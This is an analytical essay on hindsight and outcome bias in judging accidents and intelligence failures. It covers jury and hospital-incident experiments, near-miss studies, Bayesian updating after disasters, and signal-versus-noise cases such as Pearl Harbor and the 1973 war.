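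The evidence was mixed. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the previous 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. An engineer described how a blockage could cause a flood, and the city's own disaster commission recommended in a memorandum that the city consider a winter operator. The current dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in 10 years. A retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years but could not recall the particular occasions. If a flood needed both dangerously high water and a blockage, its yearly chance based on these records was below about 8 percent. The evidence therefore leaned slightly against hiring a winter operator, but the old records were an uncertain guide because the new bridge had never stood through a winter.

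Given nearly identical testimony, 19 of 25 students acting as planners in foresight would not have hired the operator, yet 15 of 26 acting as jurors in hindsight found the city liable for making that choice.

The third group heard the trial with a warning. At the start, the judge told them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways things could have gone. The defense lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. Of the 25 people in this group, 14 found the city liable. The warning made no visible difference, but with groups this small, a real improvement of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that methods that worked in earlier experiments required people to state or write down reasons for other outcomes, while the jurors in their study only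 had to think of them.

The probability estimates were higher in hindsight too. Combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report for each verdict gives about 9 percent for the planners and 13 percent for all the jurors. The 10 percent threshold fell between these averages, so a rise of four points was enough to change many verdicts.

These estimates may not have driven the verdicts, however. Jurors who held the city liable put the probability at 17.8 percent on average, and planners who wanted the operator put it at 15.9 percent. The averages were 6.5 percent for jurors who did not hold the city liable and 7.0 percent for planners who did not want the operator. Among people who reached the same verdict, estimates hardly depended on whether they knew about the flood. Some jurors may have decided that the city should pay for the bakery and then chosen a number above the 10 percent cutoff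 to match. Kamin and Rachlinski believe that hindsight bias produced the verdicts and that people then anchored their estimates on the cutoff. That is plausible, but outcome bias or sympathy for the bakery would explain the data almost as well.

A hearing also differs from a trial in purpose as well as timing, because a planning committee decides whether to spend money, while a court decides who pays for damage that has already happened. The jurors received no instruction that the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, which may have inflated the findings of liability. They also did not deliberate, but most civil suits settle, so individual lawyers often make these judgments without a jury.

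The size of the gap is also uncertain. If 24 percent of people would require a precaution in foresight, an average hindsight bias of .39 standard deviations would raise the share to about 38 percent. In the two trial groups together, the share was 57 percent. But with 76 students, the 95 percent interval for the 33-point gap runs from roughly 11 to 54 points, which just includes the gap of about 14 points that an average bias would produce. The experiment is good evidence that knowing about an accident makes an unused precaution look more necessary, but weak evidence of how much more.

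Later tests with more realistic participants found similar effects. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed jury-eligible citizens a video summary of an environmental lawsuit. Some judged in foresight whether a railroad should obey an order to stop running trains on a section of track declared hazardous. Others learned that an accident had happened and judged whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. Almost every measure differed sharply between foresight and hindsight. Participants in the role of jurors showed slightly smaller effects on liability than those who gave a personal opinion as citizens.

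Hastie and colleagues also set the damage from the accident at $240,000 for some participants and $24 million for others. Knowing that there had been an accident affected participants' judgments, but the hundredfold difference in damage had no effect on any measure.

Professional training does not remove this bias either. Oeberst and Goeckenjan tested judges in 2016 and found that hindsight biased their assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

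### Worse harm, more blame

Hospital investigators often see the same error, such as a wrong dose, harm one patient but not another. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three invented incidents, involving a fall, an X-ray and a wrong dose, along with an investigation's findings on each. Each incident had three versions that differed only in whether the patient suffered little or no harm, suffered severe harm, or died. The events and contributing factors stayed the same. Each participant saw one incident with each outcome. The participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety or investigation.

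Participants rated each incident on five-point scales and chose up to five of eight recommendations, two of which were punitive. The first three rows below give average ratings:

| | No or low harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsibility | 2.99 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| Avoidability | 4.02 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Importance of investigating | 4.09 | 4.48 | 4.73 |
| Participants choosing a punitive recommendation | 19% | 19% | 29% |

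Participants' ratings of responsibility rose with harm, but by only about a quarter of a point. Punitive recommendations rose only when the patient died, and even then most participants made none. A combined score for how much recommendations targeted individuals instead of systems did not change significantly.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces these biases. Experts did hold staff less responsible overall than the public or other healthcare staff did, but there is little sign that a death affected their judgments less. The number of experts choosing a punitive recommendation went from 6 of 41 after little or no harm to 10 of 41 after a death, a rise of 10 percentage points, compared with 9 points for the public and 13 for healthcare staff. The rise among experts is only four people, so it is weak evidence.

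The flat row matters most for preventability claims, because it shows that participants thought the incidents about equally avoidable whether the patient was unharmed or died. Avoidability ratings had room to rise, since ratings of the importance of investigating started from almost the same level and climbed to 4.73. So a worse result made people more inclined to blame and punish someone for the incident, without making it seem more preventable.

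This does not show that judgments of avoidability are free of hindsight bias. In all three versions the error had already occurred, and every participant had read an investigation's account of what contributed to it. Nobody estimated the risk beforehand, so we can't tell whether the ratings of about 4 are accurate or inflated. The railroad experiment suggests a way to reconcile the results, since there too the existence of an accident changed people's judgments but its size did not. Calling an incident avoidable also claims less than calling it preventable with known precautions. A participant could agree that an incident was avoidable without believing that staff had a known remedy or that the remedy was worth its cost. The public gave the highest ratings for avoidability (4.31), and clinical experts, who know the work, gave the lowest (3.78).

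The word "responsible" is just as ambiguous. In the bypass replication, raters held the decision-maker more responsible after a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than after a failure (5.51), the opposite of the hospital result. But those raters judged responsibility for a decision, while Lea's participants judged responsibility for causing an incident. Readers of a finding that staff were "responsible" need to know which of these the investigators meant.

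Learning of a good outcome can also change opinions of a plan. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, had groups of doctors discuss a psychiatric case and revealed the outcome halfway through. Doctors who learned that no harm had followed thought far better of the original plan than they had before. The results were preliminary, with a sample of ten, and learning the outcome did not change which plan the doctors themselves favored.

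### When nothing goes wrong

Outcome bias also leads people to excuse bad decisions that end well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, in which chance helped to avert failure. The raters included students as well as NASA employees and contractors. They in effect gave the near-miss manager credit for luck, with ratings close to those for the successful manager and very different from those for the manager whose mission failed.

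Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect what people do next. All participants received the same failure data, and some also read a paragraph about near misses. This group was more likely to choose a risky option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

A small reduction in that estimate could have been reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of failure on each flight is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. The overall chance is then 5.5 percent. After one safe flight, Bayes' rule lowers it to about 5.3 percent, and after three to about 4.9 percent. A few successes should reassure the engineer very little. If one of those flights came close to failing, the engineer may have reason to raise the estimate.

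The same pattern appears with hurricanes. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who had escaped damage by luck chose less insurance than people with no near miss, and some chose none. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters did the same as the public, and that a lucky escape also made both groups less willing to evacuate.

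Evidence from outside the laboratory is less consistent. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 in which people who had been lucky enough to avoid flood damage let their insurance lapse. But Dillon's *Close encounters* describes research by Dow and Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no sign that this had made people ignore the warnings about the next storm, Fran.

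How people interpret a near miss may explain some of the difference. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguish near misses seen as disasters that did not happen, which encourage risk-taking, from those seen as disasters that almost happened, which encourage precaution. The Washington controllers who asked to move the helicopter route after the near collision in 2013 evidently saw that event as a disaster that almost happened.

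Near misses make it harder to correct for hindsight by going back to what people thought beforehand. An official who has watched a risky practice end well for years may sincerely underestimate the danger. If a reviewer gives a higher estimate after an accident, the difference may come partly from the reviewer's hindsight and partly from the official's complacency. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that the planners in their own experiment may have underestimated the chance of a flood because it had not happened yet. Under the Hand formula, what matters is what the official should have known, so an old estimate is evidence of the right probability but does not settle it.

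Organizations can become better at noticing near misses. Madsen and other researchers examined records of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to ScienceBlog, NASA was more likely to recognize near misses, instead of treating them as successes, when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. Other things at NASA also changed over those two decades, so the leaders' emphasis may not have been the only reason.

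## What can properly be learned from the outcome

A disaster is also evidence of how great the risk was. If a new type of boiler explodes in its first year, people who thought it safe should reconsider. Some philosophers and legal scholars argue that much of what psychologists call hindsight bias is this ordinary kind of learning. If so, reviewers are often right to raise their estimate of a risk after an accident, and training them not to would make their reviews worse.

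In 1975 Fischhoff imagined a judge who knew of four wars just like the one between the British and the Gurkhas, two of which the Gurkhas had won. If the judge then learned that the Gurkhas had won a fifth, he could properly put their chances above 50 percent. Fischhoff suspected that knowing the outcome changed people's actual judgments by much more than this.

### One accident at a plant

Suppose a reviewer knows that a chemical plant's yearly risk of a serious accident is either 1 percent or 10 percent, and thinks the two equally likely. The reviewer's estimate is therefore 5.5 percent. Then the plant has an accident. This was ten times as likely at the higher risk, so by Bayes' rule the even odds become 10 to 1 in favor of the higher figure, and the new estimate is

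(10/11 × 10%) + (1/11 × 1%) ≈ 9.2%

Suppose also that an accident costs $100 million, and that a precaution costing $7 million a year would prevent it. Under the Hand formula, the precaution is worth buying if the annual risk is above 7 percent. The precaution looks unjustified to the reviewer before the accident and justified after it, and both calculations are correct.

The 9.2 percent is now the best estimate of how dangerous the plant was, and of next year's risk if nothing changes. But if the manager knew only what the reviewer knew, the right estimate before the accident was 5.5 percent. So the owner should buy the precaution now, even though the manager was right not to buy it earlier. If a report states only that "the risk was above the threshold," readers will think the manager misjudged it.

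How much one accident should raise an estimate depends on how uncertain the reviewer was. If m is the estimate beforehand and s is the standard deviation of the reviewer's uncertainty about the true risk, then

justified rise = s² / m

In the example, s is 4.5 percentage points, and 4.5² / 5.5 is about 3.7, which takes the estimate from 5.5 to 9.2 percent.

A long safe record lowers the estimate a reviewer should reach after an accident. If the plant had first run for 20 years without an accident, the reviewer's estimate would have fallen from 5.5 to about 2.2 percent. An accident in the next year would raise it to about 6.4 percent, still below the threshold. Reviewers who focus on the accident and forget the 20 safe years are right to raise their estimate, but they will raise it too far.

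If the reviewer knows the risk exactly, s is zero and one accident does not change the estimate. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who draws a card from an ordinary deck, puts it back and shuffles learns nothing about how many red cards the deck holds, but would learn something if the deck's makeup were unknown. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* makes the same point about a father who takes half of his children's money to a casino and bets it on black at roulette. The chance of losing was 52.6 percent whether he won or lost, so the result has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent.

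### What the manager may have known

The discussion so far has assumed that the manager knew no more than the reviewer. In real cases managers usually know more, so the accident is also evidence of what the manager knew beforehand. Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, points out that a long-time railroad employee or a therapist has seen a great deal that no briefing for jurors can convey. Because evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, a derailment makes it more likely that the employee had seen signs of danger.

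Suppose the true risk was either 1 or 10 percent, and the plant manager had received an inspection that identifies the right figure four times out of five. Before the accident, a reviewer who has not seen the result should think it equally likely to be good (1 percent) or bad (10 percent). After the accident, the chance that it was bad rises to about 75 percent. A bad result would have put the manager's own estimate of the risk at 8.2 percent, above the threshold for buying the precaution. The accident is therefore fair evidence that the manager should have acted.

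Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, works through a similar case with urns of colored balls and sets two conditions for this kind of inference. The other person must have been in a position to know about the risk, and must now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. The second condition matters a lot for investigations because if the reviewer obtains the inspection results and they were good, the manager's estimate should have been 2.8 percent, and the accident no longer counts against the manager.

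An accident can also be evidence of carelessness. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that an outcome is a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision maker had, or should have had, more information than the judge. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, a reply to them, objected that this was a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent: bad decisions tend to end badly, this one ended badly, so it was probably bad.

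Lipshitz's objection rules out concluding from the outcome that the decision was probably bad, but not that it is more likely to have been bad than it seemed before. Suppose one plant in ten is careless, and carelessness doubles the yearly risk of an accident. After an accident, the chance that the plant was careless rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. The accident is evidence of carelessness, but a board that assumed carelessness after every such accident would be wrong more than four times in five. If carelessness multiplied the risk by 20, the chance would rise to about 69 percent, and suspicion would be reasonable. The strength of the evidence depends on how much carelessness raises the risk and how common it is, and accident reports seldom include either number.

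### When everyone has the same file

Hedden's other argument applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence that the manager had, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. Hedden imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 99.9 percent chance of the cancer, and the other gives 0.1 percent. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst learns from the outcome that the first version is probably correct, and so that the data probably supported the prediction all along.

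*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, extends the argument to people's views of their own past opinions. It argues that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure exactly what they think should conclude, after an event, that they had expected it somewhat more than they would otherwise have supposed. Sanchirico disagrees, holding that it is irrational to use the outcome to work out what you would have thought without it. On this narrow point, the essay is more convincing if someone really cannot tell what they would have thought, but its argument does not excuse a person who could look up a written forecast.

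One objection to Hedden is that a perfectly rational person would already know what the evidence supported and so would have nothing to learn about it from the outcome. Hedden doubts this, but also replies that human reviewers are not perfect reasoners, so it is sensible for them to learn from the outcome. That reply seems right, but the manager had the same limits. If competent reviewers with the complete file could not tell whether it supported 1 percent or 10 percent until the plant blew up, it is hard to fault the manager for failing to see that it supported 10 percent, though it may have.

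### Outcomes as evidence in court

American courts disagree about whether jurors should hear how things turned out. Wittlin begins with *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer ordered two men in a car to raise their hands and then shot the driver dead when he reached into his coat. The driver was unarmed. A majority of the federal appeals court held that this fact was irrelevant, because jurors must judge the officer on what he knew when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help jurors decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's description.

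Wittlin's solution is to separate facts from judgments. An unarmed man is less likely to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the missing weapon is evidence about how he moved. But jurors can't use it to decide how threatening a movement must be before an officer may shoot. Similarly, the plant accident is evidence about the probability P in the Hand formula, but not about how much an owner should spend to avoid a given risk, which is a judgment.

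Wittlin also notes that every negligence case involves an injury. An injury may be good evidence of negligence when compared across all decisions, but it cannot help a court tell a strong claim from a weak one. Accident boards face much the same problem because, as Baron and Hershey remark, we do not usually appoint commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well.

Research on hindsight bias has led some scholars to propose protecting defendants from it, for example by raising the burden of proof or deferring to an industry's customary precautions. In *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, Peters (1999) argued that lawmakers should wait, because trials also have features that favor defendants and researchers had not tested whether foresight or hindsight estimates were closer to the true risk. But he conceded that even if hindsight estimates were more accurate, using them would hold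 defendants to a standard that a reasonable person in their position would not have recognized at the time.

Hedden and Sanchirico both worry that efforts to remove hindsight bias could backfire. Sanchirico suggests that jurors may otherwise infer less from outcomes than they properly should, and that hindsight bias makes up the difference by shifting their judgments in the same direction. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that the two errors are similar in size, and it would be a coincidence if they were.

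### How much of the measured effect this explains

One result of Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment fits the defense well. The jurors' average estimate of the yearly flood risk was about 4 percentage points above the planners' 9 percent. By the s² / m rule, a juror who put the risk at 9 percent, give or take 6 points, should raise it by 4 points after a flood. That much uncertainty seems reasonable for a new bridge.

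So the whole rise could be correct as an estimate of how dangerous the bridge was. But the jurors were instructed to judge what the city could have known when it made its decision. Sanchirico suggests that jurors may have credited the city, which built and ran the bridge, with knowledge that the testimony left out. If they did, some of the rise would be a fair judgment of that too. The experiment cannot show how many jurors reasoned this way.

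In Baron and Hershey's roulette gambles, the raters knew everything that the gambler knew, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the outcome. Rational updating therefore explains none of the gap between their ratings of winning and losing bets.

In the medical cases, participants could more easily imagine that the physician had extra information. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician had no further information, and kept only the ratings of people who said that outcomes should not count. On the 60-point scale, ratings after success and failure differed by 3.0 points for the heart operation and 2.3 for the liver operation. In the second experiment, without these safeguards, the differences had been 4.2 and 5.7. Perhaps imagined information and the belief that outcomes ought to count together produced about half of the original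 effect. The two groups had only 41 and 29 students, though, so chance could account for much of the change between experiments.

In Fischhoff's third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of others who did not. Both groups had read the same passage, so Hedden's point about hidden evidence does not apply, but his point about not knowing what the evidence supports might still apply.

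It is tempting to say that the false outcomes settle the matter, because people shifted toward them too. But a reader who believes a false report and learns from it may be reasoning well from bad information. The true reports are a fairer test. If people draw sound inferences from a true outcome, knowing it should on average bring their guesses closer to what the other students really answered. Fischhoff's tables allow a check on the four outcomes that were true. The figures are average probabilities in percent:

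| Passage | Answers of students not told the outcome | Guesses by students not told | Guesses by students told |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and Gurkhas | 29.4 | 26.4 | 39.4 |
| Near-riot in Atlanta | 11.3 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| First therapy patient | 34.4 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| Second therapy patient | 26.9 | 22.4 | 36.6 |

The students who knew the true outcome guessed too high every time, by about 8 points on average. Those who did not know it missed by about 3.5 points, sometimes high and sometimes low. Four passages are very few, and the Gurkha result depends on the comparison group. The first row uses Hebrew-speaking readers, but an English-speaking group gave the British 33.8 percent, slightly closer to the guess of the students who knew. Still, on this evidence, knowing the true outcome made people worse at judging what others had thought.

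Doctors made a similar error in an experiment by Neal Dawson and colleagues (1988), which Peters describes. Among doctors and medical students who had not been told the correct diagnosis in four cases, 30 percent ranked it first. Among those who had been told, 50 percent said they would have ranked it first.

The s² / m rule roughly estimates how much of Fischhoff's result could be legitimate. Being told an outcome, true or false, raised guesses by 8.7 points from an average of about 25. To justify that rise, a student would have to be unsure of the other group's average answer by about 15 points in either direction. An uncertainty of 5 points would justify a rise of only 1 point, and 10 points would justify a rise of 4. Nobody measured how unsure the students were, but if it was between 5 and 10 points, rational updating explains between about a tenth and a half of the effect. This estimate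 is generous, because the rule assumes that the other students' answers were well matched to how often such things happen.

Early in a real inquiry, the outcome is probably more useful as evidence of whether the manager should have acted, because the people involved still hold most of the information and may have reasons to keep it to themselves. It becomes less useful as investigators obtain the inspections, memos and test results that those people had. Once the file is complete, the accident can still raise the estimate of next year's risk, but it adds little evidence about whether the manager should have acted.

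## How warnings are picked out of noise after the event

The file on a disaster usually holds many warnings that came to nothing and perhaps one that came true. A reviewer who knows the outcome can go straight to that one without counting the others. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, an official inquiry held that, with more imagination, "someone should have concluded that Pearl Harbor was a likely point of Japanese attack", as quoted in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter instead argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that officials had evidence of an attack on Hawaii but also had plenty of evidence of attacks elsewhere, and could tell which evidence mattered only after the bombs had fallen.

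### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Wohlstetter called information that pointed to what actually happened a signal, and information that pointed to other outcomes noise.

The warnings before Pearl Harbor look impressive when they are listed together. An air attack on the harbor had been a standard scenario in the Navy's annual exercises since 1928, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper reported that General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, saw a danger of an air raid on Oahu, where the harbor lies. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) cites a December 1940 memo in which Rear Admiral Claude Bloch told Navy leaders that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on the harbor. By early December 1941 the Navy knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes.

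In 1941 these signals reached officials mixed with much other information. HNN's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002), which summarizes Wohlstetter's book, lists warnings that Japan would invade Soviet Siberia, the Dutch East Indies or the Philippines, or, most often, attack the Panama Canal. On November 27 the Navy Department sent its commanders a message described in its opening as a "war warning". The text, which appears in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, predicted an aggressive move within days and named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo, but not Hawaii.

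That message was also right. On the first day of the war, Japan attacked two of the places the message named, and about a week later it attacked Borneo. The same message was therefore a signal for a commander in Manila but noise for one in Honolulu. Nobody could have sorted the reports into signals and noise in November, because doing so required knowing where the attack would come.

Wohlstetter wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Similarly, students in Fischhoff's experiments rated a fact as more relevant when it fitted the ending they had heard.

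Noise does not excuse everything that went wrong in Hawaii, however. Richard Frank's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference* describes how Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, did not know where Japan's carriers were and, for security reasons, did not tell Short. Short answered Washington's warning by reporting that he was preparing only against subversion, and nobody in Washington challenged him. The two commanders were on the same island and could have shared what they knew without guessing the target. Their failure to do so is a stronger criticism than the inquiry's, which depends on expecting someone to have picked Pearl Harbor from a long list.

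### Nineteen mobilizations

Noise also does harm over time, because people reasonably trust a source less after it has been wrong. Wohlstetter expected frequent false alarms and thought people would have to live with them. The Yom Kippur War of October 1973, in which Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, shows how hard that can be.

The warnings before the October 1973 attack on Israel look clear in hindsight, but similar ones had been false alarms. Egypt had called up reservists and moved artillery into offensive positions, and the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Cairo and Damascus. At four in the morning on the day of the attack, a trusted source told Israel's head of military intelligence that war would begin that afternoon. But Gladwell (2003) notes in *Connecting the Dots* that Egypt had also mobilized in 1971, in December 1972, and 19 times between January and October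 1973 without going to war. The trusted source's previous two warnings had been wrong. Mobilizing Israel's citizen army was also expensive and might have provoked a war.

Suppose Israeli analysts had treated each Egyptian mobilization in 1973 as another draw from the same urn. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives

(wars + 1) / (mobilizations + 2) = 1/21

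or about 5 percent for the next one. Nineteen false alarms justify a good deal of calm, though hardly certainty, and a 5 percent chance of invasion might still have been worth an expensive precaution.

Egypt deliberately misled Israel before attacking in 1973. Copple describes how the Egyptian army held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal to accustom Israel to seeing troops there, and how it announced the release of 20,000 reservists two days before the attack. When an adversary produces false alarms on purpose, a long run of them is no evidence that the next will be false too.

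Israeli intelligence also relied on a bad test. Its analysts assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter a counterattack, a set of assumptions known as "the Concept". They therefore watched the airfields, while Egypt planned to begin with a ground crossing. Gladwell's account makes the surprise look almost unavoidable, and Copple's makes it look more like a mistake. The two accounts are compatible, since the troop movements were ambiguous and the analysts were using the wrong test to interpret them. The departure of the Soviet families was perhaps the best clue that this time was different, but a quarrel between Moscow and its allies would have explained it too.

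Copple concludes that military planners should stop waiting for unambiguous warnings and prepare to act on ambiguous ones. Following this advice would lead to more mobilizations that turn out to be unnecessary.

### Where to set the alarm

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s, describes the trade-off in deciding whether to sound an alarm on imperfect evidence. If harm is coming, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If no harm is coming, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

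Suppose analysts score 2,000 reports for seriousness, and 20 of the reports concern real attacks. The scores of the harmless reports follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The real ones have the same spread but average 60, so the two groups overlap heavily. The analysts sound the alarm for every report that scores above some threshold, with roughly these results:

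| Alarm threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17 | 3 | 990 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 314 |
| 70 | 3 | 17 | 45 |

After any miss, an investigator can name a lower threshold that would have caught the attack. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 would catch seven more attacks but add 676 false alarms, almost 100 for each extra attack caught. An investigator who studies only the missed attack sees that a lower threshold would have caught it, but not how many false alarms that threshold would have added.

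Better information can let analysts catch more attacks with fewer false alarms. If they learned enough to raise the average score of the real reports from 60 to 70, a threshold of 60 would catch 17 attacks instead of 10, with the same 314 false alarms. Or they could raise the threshold to 70 and still catch 10, with 45 false alarms.

The threshold for acting on a report depends on the consequences of each kind of error, so it can't be derived from the theory alone. Under the Hand formula, a report warrants action when the probability that it is real exceeds B/L, the burden of acting divided by the loss.

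### A thousand open concerns

The same arithmetic applies to safety engineering. Suppose a program has 1,000 open safety concerns that look equally serious. Two of them will each cause a $2 billion loss unless someone fixes them, and nobody knows which two. Fixing each one costs $5 million.

When one of the losses occurs, investigators find the signed and dated concern in the files and compare the $5 million fix with the $2 billion loss, which makes neglecting it look inexcusable. But before the loss, the program's managers couldn't tell which two of the 1,000 concerns would lead to disaster. Fixing all of them would have cost $5 billion and averted $4 billion of losses, and fixing some at random would have done no better per dollar on average. Each concern had a 0.2 percent chance of being one of the two, so leaving it open carried an expected loss of $4 million, less than the $5 million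 cost of the fix.

Now suppose that a test could have narrowed the list to 100 concerns, including both of the dangerous ones:

| What the program fixes | Cost of the fixes | Losses averted |
|---|---|---|
| The one concern that investigators found afterward | $5 million | $2 billion |
| All 1,000, with no way to tell them apart | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| The 100 that the test picks out | $500 million | $4 billion |

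With the test, each remaining concern has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous and an expected loss of $40 million, eight times the cost of fixing it. If managers had the results and did nothing, the investigators' harsh verdict would be right.

The verdict depends on whether the managers could tell the warnings apart. An investigator can't learn this from the file on the fatal concern alone, and has to read the other 999 files, or at least a sample of them.

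The test does not need to be very good. The program breaks even at 800 fixes, so fixing the rest would have been worthwhile if a free check had ruled out more than 200 concerns without dismissing a dangerous one. Even if the test picked out 100 concerns that included only one of the two dangerous ones, the program would spend $500 million to avert a $2 billion loss. The other dangerous concern would be among the remaining 900, each with an expected loss of about $2.2 million. Since each fix costs $5 million, the managers would be right to leave those 900 alone, even though one of them would later cause a disaster.

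The lack of an existing test does not by itself clear the managers of blame. A test that found both dangerous concerns would have been worth up to $3.5 billion, the $4 billion in averted losses minus the $500 million cost of the fixes. If engineers could have developed one for $50 million, the managers' mistake was to leave the concerns unsorted. That is a different charge from ignoring a warning, and it requires evidence that people at the time could have seen how to build the test.

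### Acting on every warning that looked as bad

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, made the general argument in an essay, *Hindsight bias* (2007), using the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as his example. Engineers traced the accident to a seal called an O-ring, and there had been earlier warnings about these seals. He argued that preventing the accident would have meant attending to every warning sign that looked as severe at the time. He accepted that NASA could have followed such a policy, but said it would have cost far more than fixing the O-rings.

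Yudkowsky also thought that people who overlook the resources effective caution requires learn lessons that are too narrow. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration banned box cutters from airplanes, as if the only failure had been not banning them earlier. The broader lesson, in his view, is that effective caution takes a lot of resources, because the next danger will not look as obvious as the last one does now.

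Readers objected in the comments. One, posting as Andrew, wrote that he would like the FBI to pursue al-Qaeda plots, Mafia activity and nuclear material for sale, and asked, "Sometimes hindsight is valid, right?" Another, David Balan, pointed to evidence that the officials in charge of preventing terrorism had worried about something much like what happened, and that their superiors had ignored them. Yudkowsky asked in reply which 50 other things those officials had worried about.

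Yudkowsky asked the right question but did not answer it, and his argument needs the answer. Balan's charge is serious if the officials had three equal worries, but much weaker if they had 50. Yudkowsky called a policy of following up every equally severe warning "prohibitively expensive" without estimating how many there were or what following them up would cost. A general policy of caution can be expensive and still worthwhile. In the program with 1,000 concerns, if each loss were $3 billion instead of $2 billion, fixing every concern would cost $5 billion and avoid $6 billion in losses, even though no one could tell the concerns apart.

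Writing about September 11, Gladwell reports that the FBI's counterterrorism division had 68,000 outstanding, unassigned leads going back to 1995, and guesses that no more than a few hundred were useful. If 300 were useful, that is about one in 227. He uses the figure to show how much noise the analysts faced, and it does, but it could equally be evidence that the FBI failed to sort the leads, since nobody had been assigned to follow them. To decide, one would need to know how many hours a typical lead took to check and how often a quick check separated the useful leads from the rest.

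### Too few specific signals

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer who teaches at the Naval Postgraduate School, rejects Wohlstetter's diagnosis. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he argues that surprise attacks succeed because intelligence agencies have too little precise information about the particular plot, or because decision makers are unwilling to act on what they hear. On this view, the analysts at Pearl Harbor never had the vital message, rather than losing it among others.

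Dahl distinguishes strategic warning, which concerns broad and long-term dangers, from tactical warning, which concerns a specific attack, target or attacker. He thinks strategic warnings are common before disasters and do little to prevent them. In *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020) he applies this to the coronavirus pandemic. In January 2019 the US Director of National Intelligence warned of a large outbreak of contagious disease, which looks prophetic now. But the same testimony warned of growing threats from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, and gave no reason to prepare for a pandemic before the others.

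His best evidence is the contrast between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Pearl Harbor, the Navy had not broken Japan's main fleet code. By the spring of 1942, codebreakers in Hawaii under Commander Joseph Rochefort could read a small part of it, according to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway Five Intelligence Takeaways for Today* (2025). They concluded that "AF", the Japanese code for the next target, was Midway. To check, the Americans had the garrison there radio, unencrypted, that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

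This was an easy test that separated one explanation from all the others, like the test that cut 1,000 concerns to 100. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had taken over the Pacific Fleet, believed the result and had his carriers waiting.

Comparing failures with successes in this way improves on studying failures alone. Cynthia Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government, so a researcher who collects famous cases will collect mostly misses. Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012. Herman Reinhold, reviewing it for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found the comparison with Midway the most convincing part but the treatment of nine other conventional surprise attacks cursory.

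In his review *Constructing Cassandra*, CIA historian Randy Burkett (2017) praises Dahl's book but thinks Dahl expects too much of intelligence agencies. If leaders reject a warning, Dahl attributes this to its lack of clarity or detail and still counts the result as an intelligence failure. That makes part of his theory hard to test, because under it a warning that leaders ignored was, almost by definition, not specific enough.

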